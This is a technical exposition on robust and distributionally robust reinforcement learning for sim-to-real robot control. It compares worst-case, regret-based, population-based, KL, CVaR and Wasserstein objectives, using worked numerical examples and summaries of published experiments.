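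Blaming the uncertainty set for the pessimism means admitting that the solution can depend entirely on where the designer draws the set's boundary, which is usually where the designer knows least. Leaving out a simulator because it is too far-fetched also requires a judgment about likelihood, which the worst-case approach was supposed to make unnecessary. A designer can avoid that judgment by excluding only simulators that no policy can handle, but then has to find out which ones those are.

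### Physics that change at every step

Even a well-chosen range of parameters can produce too much caution if the adversary can pick a new value at every step. This caused the 10-point loss in the previous section's floor-crossing example. Letting the adversary change the value at every step can also change which policy is best.

Suppose a robot has to move a cart and then stop it. The robot pushes the cart with an impulse of 2 newton-seconds, lets it roll for one second, and then pulls it back with an equal and opposite impulse. The cart's mass is between 1 and 2 kilograms. Each impulse changes the speed of a 1-kilogram cart by 2 meters per second and that of a 2-kilogram cart by 1 meter per second. The return is the distance rolled in meters, minus four times the speed that remains after the pull.

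| Mass during push (kg) | Mass during pull (kg) | Distance (m) | Remaining speed (m/s) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

If the mass is fixed, the pull removes exactly the speed that the push gave the cart. The return is therefore at least 1 for every mass from 1 to 2 kilograms. An adversary that can change the mass between the two steps lowers the return to −3.

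A robot that never pushes has a return of 0 whatever the mass. Pushing has a positive worst-case return if the mass is fixed, but a negative one if the mass can change. Measuring the cart's speed before pulling doesn't help, because the robot still doesn't know what mass the adversary will choose for the pull, and every rule for choosing the pull from the speed has a negative worst-case return. Training against the step-wise adversary would therefore produce a robot that never moves the cart, although it could safely move a cart of any fixed mass in the range.

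Grand-Clément gives an example in which the step-wise adversary removes the whole return. A system has two states and earns 1 each time it stays in the same state. One set of physics always sends it to the first state, and the other always sends it to the second. By alternating between them, the adversary makes the system change state at every step, so the return is zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 10 or 9 if the adversary must keep one set of physics throughout, and about 5 if it must keep the most harmful fixed mixture of the two.

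Researchers accept this extra pessimism largely because it makes the problem easier to compute. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, only rectangular sets work with dynamic programming. Specifying a realistic range for one shared parameter does not by itself remove the pessimism. Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary can choose again at each step after seeing the current state, any uncertainty set has the same effect as a larger, rectangular one. But Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson point out in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) that in many applications, designers want protection against physics that stay the same throughout an episode.

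Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, tested an adversary that can change the physics only slowly. They used five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. The adversary could move the parameters by at most 0.001 per step, so it would need 1,000 steps to take one parameter across its full range. They added this limit to two existing methods, M2TD3 and a version of Pinto and colleagues' alternating training in which the adversary sets parameters. They then tested every controller at 1,000 grid points, with the parameters held fixed. In the table, 0 is the score of ordinary training in the default simulator and 1 is the score of M2TD3.

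| Training | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Alternating, no speed limit | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Alternating, slow adversary | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3, slow adversary | 1.02 | 2.91 |

The slow adversary raised the average score of both methods by much more than the spread between training runs (about 0.6 to 0.7). The worst-case scores did not fall overall, but they varied too much between runs (by about 0.7 to 1.3) to establish an improvement. Results also differed between robots. On the four-legged Ant, the slow adversary reduced M2TD3's worst-case score from 1.00 to −0.06, so the controller was no more robust than one with ordinary training.

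The comparison is easier to interpret for the alternating method than for M2TD3. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues treat both as methods that let the parameters change freely between steps, but Tanabe and colleagues designed M2TD3 for parameters that stay fixed during an episode. M2TD3's improvement may therefore have another cause. A slow adversary is also easier to train against, so better learning could explain part of the gain in both methods.

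The step-wise adversary's guarantee still holds when the physics is fixed. The adversary could keep one parameter value throughout, so a policy's return with any fixed value is at least its step-wise worst case. Some conditions also change quickly, such as the grip of a floor with wet patches. But the guarantee may be far below what the machine can achieve, and the designer needs a physical reason to expect rapid changes.

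### When the adversary prevents learning

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the returns of slightly different behaviors. If the adversary makes all of them fail equally badly, the comparison gives no direction for improvement. If an untrained robot in the running example's extreme simulator falls whatever it tries, it gets −100 each time and may never discover the careful shuffle that returns 50. The resulting controller has not learned the task, though an observer might mistake this for excessive caution.

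We can distinguish this failure from a pessimistic objective by looking for another policy with a higher worst-case return under the same uncertainty set and the same kind of adversary. If one exists, training did not find the max-min solution. If none exists and the controller still performs poorly in likely simulators, the pessimism comes from the objective, the set or the adversary's freedom to change the physics.

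By this test, jumping into the lava in Lava World is not a training failure, because no policy has a better worst case when the goal may be in the lava. Lanier and colleagues also wanted to compare objectives rather than the quality of their training, so they used policy space response oracles, a method that keeps a collection of strategies for each side. Each round, it finds the best mixture of each side's strategies against the other's, then adds new strategies. With enough rounds, the result approaches a solution of the full game.

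Lanier and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots are harder to classify because impossible tasks and failure to learn occurred together. In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary chose the distribution of random horizontal pushes on the robot's torso, and some of its choices made progress virtually impossible. The researchers report that the worst-case adversary consistently created such conditions and that learning failed. The resulting controllers did poorly even when tested only with pushes that a trained policy could handle.

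On six tasks, Tanabe and colleagues measured a higher worst-case return for domain randomization than for M2TD3. These are probably clearer cases of training failure, because a pessimistic objective would not lower the worst-case return.

The evidence from Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues is more ambiguous. In HalfCheetah, alternating training with no limit on how fast the adversary could change the parameters scored 0.13 with the worst fixed parameters, while domain randomization scored 1.07. The low score may reflect a training failure, or it may arise because the policy was trained for parameters that change at every step but tested on fixed ones. The policy might still do better than domain randomization against the stronger adversary it was trained for, which these tests did not include.

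These failures can occur even when every task is solvable. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson note that gradient-based training can stop at a point where small changes help neither the policy nor the adversary, even though the policy does not solve the max-min problem. They cite training against a population of adversaries as one way to reduce this risk.

The worst-case objective can be harder to optimize than the average. A better training algorithm could solve this problem without changing the objective, but an engineer has to use the controller that training actually produces. On those six tasks, training for the average would have produced a controller with better worst-case performance.

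## Can the adversary be restrained without assigning probabilities?

Several methods keep a worst-case adversary but limit the simulators it can choose or change its objective. The designer doesn't have to say how likely each simulator is, but usually has to supply something else, such as the return a good policy should be able to reach.

### Excluding tasks that no policy can solve

A single impossible task can decide the whole worst-case solution, as the locked cabinet did in the previous section. Lanier and colleagues call their remedy feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR). Write J*(ξ) for the highest return that any policy can achieve in simulator ξ. The designer sets a threshold λ, and a simulator is λ-feasible if

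J*(ξ) ≥ λ

The aim is to train against the worst λ-feasible simulator. Nobody has a list of the feasible simulators in advance, so FARR lets the adversary choose any simulator but changes the score:

score(π, ξ) = C if J*(ξ) < λ, and J(π, ξ) otherwise

The adversary tries to minimize the score, and C is higher than any return a policy can achieve, so an infeasible simulator is worse for the adversary than any feasible one, whatever the policy. Every equilibrium of the penalized game (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone) is therefore also an equilibrium of the game with only feasible simulators, provided at least one feasible simulator exists.

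In that example, the left and middle cabinets are unlocked, and the middle one is harder to reach. Lanier and colleagues set λ to 1 and C to 500. No strategy can earn 1 when the bowl is in the locked cabinet, so the adversary is penalized 500 for hiding it there. The adversary uses the middle cabinet instead, and the robot's best response is always to try.

In the running example, the best available returns are 100 in the typical simulator, 75 in the slippery one and 50 in the extreme one. A threshold of λ = 60 removes the extreme simulator. In the remaining two simulators, the worst-case return is 60 for the fast policy, 75 for the balanced one and 50 for the cautious one, so the worst-case objective now selects the balanced policy.

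This result depends heavily on λ. When λ is 50 or below, the extreme simulator stays in the set and the cautious policy wins. When λ is between 75 and 100, only the typical simulator remains and the fast policy wins. Returns in excluded simulators also have no effect on which policy wins, so with λ = 60, the balanced policy would win even if it scored −1,000 in the extreme simulator.

Lanier and colleagues recommend deriving λ from the requirements of the task, ideally as the lowest return an optimal controller would get in any condition it will meet in use. This still requires judging which conditions will occur, but not how likely each one is. They add that if λ is unknown, tuning one number may be easier than setting limits on many simulator parameters.

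Estimating J*(ξ) takes the most computation. FARR trains a separate policy on each candidate simulator, which took up to 7 million steps per policy in the robot experiments. If a policy fails to learn a solvable task, FARR will wrongly treat that simulator as infeasible and leave the controller unprepared for it.

### Scoring the adversary by regret

Another remedy is to measure each policy against what was possible in the same simulator. The regret of a policy is

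regret(π, ξ) = J*(ξ) − J(π, ξ)

and the objective is to minimize the largest regret over all ξ in Ξ. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule, minimax regret, in 1951. In the running example, the regrets are:

| Policy | Typical | Slippery | Extreme | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 15 | 150 | 150 |
| Balanced | 15 | 0 | 30 | **30** |
| Cautious | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Minimax regret selects the balanced policy without a threshold. It rejects the cautious policy because that policy gives up 50 points in the typical simulator, a loss that the worst-case objective does not count.

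Using regret also handles some impossible tasks. On the previous section's frictionless floor, every walking policy gets −100. If only walking policies are available, they all have zero regret there, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing that floor. This fails if a policy can avoid the loss by refusing the task. If the robot can also stand still for a return of 0, each walking policy has a regret of 100 on the frictionless floor, and standing still has a regret of 100 in the typical simulator. The balanced, cautious and motionless policies then tie on maximum regret. With λ = 60, FARR would remove the frictionless floor whether or not the robot can stand still.

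Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used regret to generate training environments. The designer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an adversary chooses the values. Computing true regret would require the best policy for every maze, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it by training two policies, a protagonist and an antagonist. The protagonist is the main policy, and the antagonist is there for comparison. Both attempt each maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it. Both policies fail in an unsolvable maze, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for generating one.

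Dennis and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every task where success is possible. The gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of returns within either group, and some policy must succeed on every solvable task. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, since it can only fall short of another success or, on an impossible task, of another failure. A policy that fails a solvable task has a regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret never selects it.

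The adversary built small mazes, and Dennis and colleagues then tested the policies on mazes designed by hand. PAIRED's policies solved one called Labyrinth in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent after worst-case training and none after domain randomization. In another test, on the simulated Hopper, the adversary applied torques to the joints. When the torques were no longer limited, the worst-case adversary drove the return to zero. PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable, and the resulting policies performed better under changes in mass and friction. The worst-case method might have done better with a carefully chosen limit on the torques.

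### A guarantee for linear systems

Regret also appears in the theory of sim-to-real transfer. In *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) studied systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise. The controller receives only noisy measurements, which may not reveal the whole state. They call their objective robust adversarial training, but it is minimax regret, because it minimizes the largest gap between a policy's cost and the lowest possible cost in the same simulator. Their guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply to methods that maximize the lowest return, such as Pinto and colleagues'.

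The guarantee is that the policy's excess cost on the real system, over a task of H steps, grows no faster than about

√(δH)

where δ measures how complex the set of simulators is. If δ stays about the same, a task 100 times as long has only about 10 times the excess cost, so the average loss per step falls to a tenth.

By definition, no policy has a smaller maximum regret than the minimax-regret policy, so Hu and colleagues only need to find some policy with low regret in every simulator. They construct one that estimates the physics from recent measurements and actions, and adjusts its control as the estimate improves. The guarantee therefore depends on memory. They also show that, for some sets of simulators, no policy can avoid an excess cost that grows like √H.

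The assumptions are strong. One of the simulators must match the real system exactly, and training must solve the minimax problem. The real system must also settle without control, which excludes a balanced pole and a standing two-legged robot.

### Regret and the hardest solvable tasks

A policy's regret can be largest on an easy task. For example, if the running example contains only the typical and slippery simulators, the fast and balanced policies tie with a maximum regret of 15. The balanced policy's regret comes from the typical simulator, the easier of the two. Its worst-case return is 75, compared with 60 for the fast policy, but minimax regret does not compare worst-case returns. If the fast policy returned 101 in the typical simulator instead of 100, minimax regret would select it.

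Dennis and colleagues note that an adversary rewarded for regret can gain most from the easiest task that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves, because the antagonist gets a higher return by finishing quickly. This helps the protagonist learn step by step but is less suitable for a designer who wants the highest possible return on the hardest solvable task.

Lanier and colleagues compared the objectives directly in Lava World, with λ set to −10, which excludes every goal in the lava. Training for regret produced a mixture of goals that were mostly safe squares, so it avoided the worst of the problem that had caused worst-case training and domain randomization to fail. FARR's policy still had a higher worst-case return over the safe goals than the regret-trained policy.

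In the tests with random pushes on simulated robots, where worst-case training had failed, Lanier and colleagues used three thresholds per robot and measured each controller's lowest average return over the feasible distributions of pushes. FARR produced robust controllers across the thresholds, whereas domain randomization and regret succeeded only in some cases, such as Hopper at the highest threshold, where both did well. These tests excluded infeasible pushes using the same threshold λ that FARR used in training, so they establish its advantage only when the designer knows the right threshold.

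Regret has another weakness when two tasks look the same but require different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a hidden goal at the left or right end. Finding the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns −1, so a policy that guesses gets 0 on average and has a regret of 1. Training cannot reduce this regret. It could reduce the regret on ordinary mazes, but that is at most 0.9, so the adversary earns more from the T-mazes and eventually generates nothing else. The policy may then never learn to solve ordinary mazes.

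Robots can face the same problem if, say, two floors look identical but one requires short steps. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a lower bound on the regret.

The proof in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* assumes that the wrong action has a regret of at least δ on either floor. A policy that takes the first action with probability p then has a regret of at least (1 − p)δ on one floor and pδ on the other, so its regret is at least δ/2 on one of them.

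Beukman and colleagues propose solving the game in stages. The first stage finds a minimax-regret policy. Each later stage fixes the policy's behavior in every situation that can arise in the mazes the adversary has already chosen, then minimizes the largest regret over the remaining mazes. This never raises the overall maximum regret, and the policy can still learn the ordinary mazes.

### Training against several adversaries

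A controller that trains against one adversary may overfit to that adversary instead of becoming robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east in a crosswind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push against it and may become unstable when the wind stops. Choosing a new random direction at every step doesn't help much, because the gusts cancel out. The robot needs some episodes with a steady north wind and others with a steady south wind.

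One method trains several adversaries, each of which adds its own commands to the robot's motor commands. The adversaries start from different random weights, and one is chosen uniformly at random for each episode. Policies trained against a single adversary did well against that adversary but far worse against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three adversaries did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs.

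Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the policies with altered friction on different parts of the body. Hopper's average return was 472 without an adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. Going from one adversary to three changed the average return much less for the other two robots, by about 7 percent for HalfCheetah and 2 percent for Ant.

In theory, the extra adversaries should not change the worst-case objective. For any fixed policy, each adversary does the most damage by choosing the worst available disturbance. If they all did so, the average over the population would equal the worst case. The benefit therefore seems to come from training, during which imperfect adversaries find different weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for the benefit.

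In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) average over only the k worst adversaries in the population. In each round they estimate the policy's return against every adversary, update the k most damaging ones, and train the policy against the k that are now most damaging. Averaging over several adversaries is meant to stop a far-fetched one from dominating, and ignoring the weak ones keeps the training hard. But perfectly optimized adversaries would again all be equally damaging, so this method, too, reduces pessimism only while the adversaries differ.

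Dong and colleagues tested the finished policies by freezing them and training new adversaries against each one. In Hopper, the normalized return was 0.84 for worst-k training, 0.70 for averaging over the whole population and 0.54 for training with a single adversary.

### Making large disturbances less rewarding

A limit on force still lets the adversary push as hard as the limit allows at every step. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, keep a limit but also change the adversary's goal, which is now to maximize

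total cost / total squared force

The cost measures how far the system strays from its target and how hard the motor works. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. The ratio resembles the one that H-infinity control bounds, but it describes a single trained adversary instead of every possible disturbance. Lee and Lee state that it gives no formal guarantee of that kind.

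As defined, the ratio can also reward an adversary for pushing very little. A pendulum that starts slightly off balance has some cost even without a push, so the ratio grows without limit as the pushes shrink to zero. In the training updates, Lee and Lee add 1 to the size of each estimate they divide by, which weakens this incentive.

Lee and Lee's main success was with a two-link pendulum balanced on a cart. Under a constant sideways force at 80 percent of the training limit, their controllers fell in 8 percent of episodes, compared with 54 to 100 percent for five other methods, including Pinto and colleagues'. But with a single pendulum, their method ranked third of six under the strongest force. They suggest that the ratio helps most when an unrestrained adversary would cause falls the controller can't recover from.

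### When the adversary's best strategy is random

An adversary that already knows the policy can choose the worst simulator for it. If neither side knows the other's choice, a predictable adversary may do little damage. In Lava World, a controller that knew the goal's location would walk straight to it, so the adversary does best by choosing the goal's square at random, with some squares more likely than others. The solution to a worst-case game can therefore include a probability distribution that no designer specified.

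The regret table for the running example gives another case. Whichever simulator the adversary chooses, one of the policies has zero regret there. But suppose it chooses the typical simulator with probability 6/13 (about 46 percent) and the extreme one with probability 7/13 (about 54 percent). The expected regrets are:

- Fast: 7/13 × 150 ≈ 80.8
- Balanced: 6/13 × 15 + 7/13 × 30 ≈ 23.1
- Cautious: 6/13 × 50 ≈ 23.1

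No policy can get its expected regret below 23.1. The controller can keep it to at most 23.1 in every simulator by using the balanced policy with probability 10/13 and the cautious one with probability 3/13. Neither side can do better, so the two mixtures form an equilibrium. Always using the balanced policy would leave a maximum regret of 30.

Neural networks can have trouble learning such mixtures. When Lanier and colleagues trained all the networks in Lava World at the same time, both FARR and PAIRED failed to converge. The policies cycled and were nearly deterministic most of the time. Their main results use policy space response oracles, which avoid this problem by calculating the mixture directly. Vinitsky and colleagues leave open whether a population of adversaries also approximates a mixture.

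The 54 percent in the example is not an estimate of how often the robot will meet the extreme simulator, which has a probability of 5 percent under p₀. It is the value at which the balanced and cautious policies have the same expected regret. Nor does letting the adversary randomize restrain it. An average over simulators can't be lower than the return in the worst one, so for any fixed policy

minimum over all distributions p on Ξ: E[J(π, ξ)] = minimum over ξ in Ξ: J(π, ξ)

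The objective changes only if some distributions are ruled out. An adversary that must stay close to p₀, for example, may be unable to raise the probability of the extreme simulator from 5 percent to 54, let alone to 100.

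## What is robustness over a worst-case distribution of simulators?

In distributional robustness, the adversary chooses a probability distribution over simulators, within limits the designer sets, instead of a single simulator. This approach uses p₀ as a rough guide, whereas domain randomization assumes p₀ is exactly right and the worst-case objective doesn't use it. Some doubt about p₀ is normal, since Muratore and colleagues describe simulator parameters as random variables with an unknown distribution.

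### The objective and its two limits

Write Q for the ambiguity set, the collection of distributions over simulators that the designer considers possible. The objective is

maximize over π: the minimum over q in Q of E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from q

The adversary sees the policy and picks the distribution q. One simulator is then drawn at random from q, and its physics stay the same for the whole episode.

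Domain randomization and worst-case robustness are the two extreme cases:

- If Q contains only p₀, the adversary has no choice, and the objective is the average return under p₀.
- If Q contains every distribution on Ξ, the minimum is the lowest return in Ξ, as the previous section noted, and the objective is the worst-case one.

Adding distributions to Q can lower a policy's score but never raise it. In the running example, the balanced policy scores 79.25 if Q contains only p₀ and 20 if Q contains every distribution.

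Averaging over several candidate distributions, instead of taking the minimum over them, produces a single distribution and so turns the problem back into domain randomization. For example, if the extreme simulator has a probability of either 0.05 or 0.25, and both seem equally likely, its overall probability is 0.15. Taking the minimum is meant for cases where the designer can't say how likely each candidate distribution is.

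Many people treat such doubts differently from ordinary risk. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people choose between betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and one with an unknown mixture, and many prefer the urn with the known mixture. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) connects the objective to this preference, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The preference explains why designers might want the objective but doesn't establish that they should use it.

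Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a shop should order if it knows only the mean and variance of demand. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) applied the idea to sequential decisions with uncertain parameters. The designer specifies nested sets of parameter values, each with a confidence level. For example, friction might lie within 10 percent of the estimate with a probability of at least 0.8, and within 30 percent for certain. The best policy maximizes the expected total reward under the worst distribution that satisfies these constraints. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) also allowed limits on means and variances, and non-overlapping sets, which can describe a floor that is either dry or wet but rarely in between.

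Both papers reduce the problem to a robust Markov decision process. To do so, Yu and Xu assume that the uncertain parameters in different states are independent. A policy's expected return then depends only on the average transition probabilities, so for the adversary, choosing a distribution amounts to choosing those averages.

This assumption does not fit a parameter that all states share. In the earlier example of a robot that pushes a cart and then stops it, suppose the cart's mass is 1 or 2 kilograms with equal probability. If the mass stays the same throughout, the average return is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If the mass is drawn separately for the push and the pull, the average over the four combinations is (2 + 1 − 2 − 3)/4 = −0.5. Yu and Xu call the version with fixed parameters "attractive for statistical reasons" but hard to solve. It is the version that matters for a robot of unknown mass,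 and the objective above uses it.

If the true distribution is in Q, the policy's expected return is at least its score. Suppose a manufacturer sells thousands of robots, each of which works on one of the three floors in the running example. If a policy scores 66 and Q contains the true proportions of floors, the average return over all the robots should be at least 66. This guarantee doesn't apply to each robot individually, and the balanced policy still returns only 20 on the extreme floor, however high its score. For a single robot with fixed but unknown physics, q can only describe what the designer believes, which makes the guarantee harder to interpret.

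### Kullback–Leibler balls

A common way to build Q is to include every distribution within a certain distance of p₀. The most popular measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q, p₀) = Σ q(ξ) ln[q(ξ) / p₀(ξ)]

The sum runs over the simulators, and natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. The divergence is zero if q equals p₀, and it grows as q moves probability to simulators that are unlikely under p₀. The KL ball contains every q with KL(q, p₀) ≤ κ, where κ is a limit the designer sets.

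Finding the worst distribution in the ball looks difficult if there are thousands of simulators, but it reduces to a search over one number. The derivation starts from an inequality that Kuhn and colleagues attribute to Donsker and Varadhan. For every function f of the simulator,

KL(q, p₀) ≥ E_q[f] − ln E_p₀[exp(f)]

where the subscript names the distribution that the average uses. Choose f = −J/η for any positive number η, multiply by η and rearrange:

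E_q[J] ≥ −η ln E_p₀[exp(−J/η)] − η KL(q, p₀)

For any q in the ball, the last term is at least −ηκ, so

E_q[J] ≥ −η ln E_p₀[exp(−J/η)] − ηκ

The right-hand side no longer contains q, so it is a lower limit on what the adversary can achieve. The best such limit comes from the η that makes it largest. It is exact, because the adversary can reach it with the distribution

q(ξ) = p₀(ξ) exp(−J(π, ξ)/η) / Z

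where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This q turns the Donsker–Varadhan inequality into an equality, and the right choice of η makes it use the budget exactly. The result is

minimum over the KL ball of E_q[J] = maximum over η > 0 of {−η ln E_p₀[exp(−J/η)] − ηκ}

If the budget is too large for any η to use up, the value is the lowest return among the simulators with positive probability under p₀.

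Mathematicians call this change of probabilities exponential tilting. If one simulator's return is η points below another's, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the other by e, or about 2.7. A large η leaves p₀ almost unchanged, and a small η puts nearly all the probability on the worst simulators. The tilted distribution is also the closest to p₀, in KL divergence, among all distributions with the same average return. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) uses this classical principle to find the density with a given mean that is closest to an exponential distribution.

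In the running example, a budget of κ = 0.24 gives the following results.

| Policy | Typical | Slippery | Extreme | Average under worst q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀, for comparison | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | – |
| Worst q for fast | 0.489 | 0.259 | 0.251 | 39 |
| Worst q for balanced | 0.503 | 0.243 | 0.254 | **66** |
| Any q for cautious | – | – | – | 50 |

The adversary raises the probability of the extreme simulator about fivefold in both cases. The balanced policy's score can be checked with the one-variable formula. At η ≈ 33.2, the term containing the average of exp(−J/η) under p₀ is about 74.0, and subtracting the budget term, 33.2 × 0.24 ≈ 8.0, leaves 66.

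The balanced policy wins for every budget between about 0.0003 and 0.88. The fast policy wins below that range, as it does under domain randomization, and the cautious policy wins above it. The lower limit is tiny because the balanced policy's average under p₀ is within 0.75 of the fast policy's, so almost any doubt about p₀ changes the choice.

With a budget of ln 20, or about 3.0, the adversary can put all the probability on the extreme simulator, since KL(q, p₀) is then 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20. The scores become −100, 20 and 50, the same as under the worst-case objective, and a larger budget doesn't change them. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) proves the general rule that no distribution on a finite set can have a KL divergence from p₀ larger than ln(1/p_min), where p_min is p₀'s smallest probability.

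Under the worst distribution for the balanced policy, the fast policy averages about 39 and the cautious policy 50. The balanced policy is therefore also the best response to that distribution, and domain randomization would have selected it if the designer had chosen those probabilities as p₀. Yu and Xu prove that a matching pair of policy and distribution exists in their setting too. But a designer can't easily find the worst distribution in advance, because it depends on the returns of the policy that training will produce.

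A designer can also drop the budget and fix η, so that each nat of divergence adds η to the return the adversary is trying to minimize. The score is then −η ln E_p₀[exp(−J/η)], a standard risk measure that penalizes low returns exponentially and can be defined without an adversary. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Haskell, 2018) cites the corresponding result for Markov decision processes.

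### Limiting how far each probability can rise

Another way to restrain the adversary is to cap the ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones:

q(ξ) ≤ p₀(ξ)/α for every ξ

with α between 0 and 1. If α = 0.30, the adversary can multiply each simulator's probability by at most 1/0.30, or about 3.33.

To minimize the average return, the adversary raises the worst simulator's probability to its cap, then the next worst's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the worst 30 percent of cases under p₀, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The average return over the worst fraction α of cases is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

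The adversary's choice for α = 0.30 is easy to calculate in the running example. For the fast and balanced policies alike, the extreme simulator is worst and the slippery one next. The extreme simulator's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.167, and the slippery one's from 0.25 to 0.833. Nothing is left for the typical simulator. The scores are:

- Fast: 0.833 × 60 + 0.167 × (−100) ≈ 33.3
- Balanced: 0.833 × 75 + 0.167 × 20 ≈ 65.8
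- Cautious: 50

CVaR also has a one-variable formula. For any number t and any q that respects the cap,

E_q[J] ≥ t − E_q[max(t − J, 0)] ≥ t − (1/α) E_p₀[max(t − J, 0)]

The first step replaces the difference t − J with zero wherever it is negative, which can only lower the result. The second uses the cap. The right-hand side again no longer depends on q, and its largest value over t is the CVaR. The best t is a return that separates the worst fraction α of cases from the rest. For the balanced policy we can use t = 75. Only the extreme simulator falls short of 75, by 55 points, so the formula gives 75 − (0.05 × 55)/0.30 ≈ 65.8.

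At α = 1, the cap forces q to equal p₀, so the objective is domain randomization. Once α falls to 0.05, the adversary can put all the probability on the extreme simulator. The balanced policy has the best CVaR between α ≈ 0.11 and α ≈ 0.95. At the lower end, its CVaR is (0.05 × 20 + 0.06 × 75)/0.11 = 50, the same as the cautious policy's.

CVaR ignores everything outside the worst fraction. If the fast policy returned 1,000 in the typical simulator instead of 100, its CVaR at α = 0.30 would still be 33.3. A KL ball keeps some weight on every simulator unless the budget is large enough to allow the full worst case, so performance in ordinary conditions still affects the score.

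A KL ball with κ = ln(1/α) contains every distribution that the cap allows, because if q never exceeds p₀/α, the logarithm in the KL formula never exceeds ln(1/α), and so neither does the divergence. The ball also contains distributions that raise a few probabilities much more. For α = 0.30, κ is about 1.20, and the balanced policy's score drops from 65.8 under the cap to about 44 in the KL ball, where the cautious policy scores higher. We therefore can't expect the same level of caution after converting α to κ with this formula.

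CVaR can also suit an engineer who believes p₀ is correct but cares more about bad outcomes than good ones. Kuhn and colleagues explain that, under mild conditions, every "coherent" measure of risk, including CVaR, equals a worst-case average over some set of distributions. Coherent measures meet a short list of requirements, such as the rule that doubling every loss doubles the risk. An engineer who distrusts the probabilities and one who fears bad outcomes can thus end up training for the same objective, but they would choose α for different reasons. The first would consider how wrong p₀ might be, and the second how much average performance to give up for protection in bad cases.

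### Wasserstein balls

KL divergence and the cap compare probabilities simulator by simulator, without accounting for how similar two simulators are. If p₀ gives friction coefficients of 0.49 and 0.10 the same probability, moving a given amount of probability from 0.50 to 0.49 counts the same under both measures as moving it to 0.10. The Wasserstein distance takes similarity into account.

Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. Moving an amount m of sand over a distance d takes m × d units of work, and the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. This is the simplest version, and others replace d with a power of d. The Wasserstein ball contains every distribution whose Wasserstein distance from p₀ is at most r.

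The designer first has to specify how far apart the simulators are. Suppose the slippery simulator is 1 unit from both the typical and the extreme one, which are 2 units apart. With r = 0.2, the adversary makes the move that lowers the average return most per unit of distance. Against the fast policy, moving probability from typical to slippery lowers the return by 40 per unit, from typical to extreme by 200/2 = 100, and from slippery to extreme by 160. The adversary therefore moves 0.20 of the probability from the slippery to the extreme simulator, and the fast policy's average return drops from 80 to 48.

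The same move is also the most damaging one against the balanced policy, but it lowers that policy's score by only 55 points per unit of probability moved, so the score is 79.25 − 11 = 68.25. The cautious policy still scores 50. The balanced policy scores highest for any r between about 0.007 and 0.73. At r = 1.65, the adversary can move all the probability to the extreme simulator.

There is a one-variable formula here as well. For any λ ≥ 0, the worst-case average is at least

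E_p₀[the minimum over ξ′ of {J(π, ξ′) + λ d(ξ, ξ′)}] − λr

and the best choice of λ makes this exact. Each simulator ξ that p₀ might draw gets replaced by the simulator ξ′ that is worst for the policy after a charge of λ per unit of distance. Kuhn and colleagues also give a simpler bound: if a policy's return changes by at most L for each unit of distance, the worst-case average is at least the ordinary average minus L × r. For the fast policy L is 160, and the bound of 80 − 160 × 0.2 = 48 happens to be exact. A policy whose return changes gently with the physics therefore needs little extra protection against errors in p₀.

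Having to choose a distance is a serious weakness when a simulator has many parameters of different kinds. The designer must decide how many milliseconds of motor delay are equivalent to one kilogram of mass, and the worst distribution depends on that choice. The KL ball and the cap on probability ratios don't require this choice.

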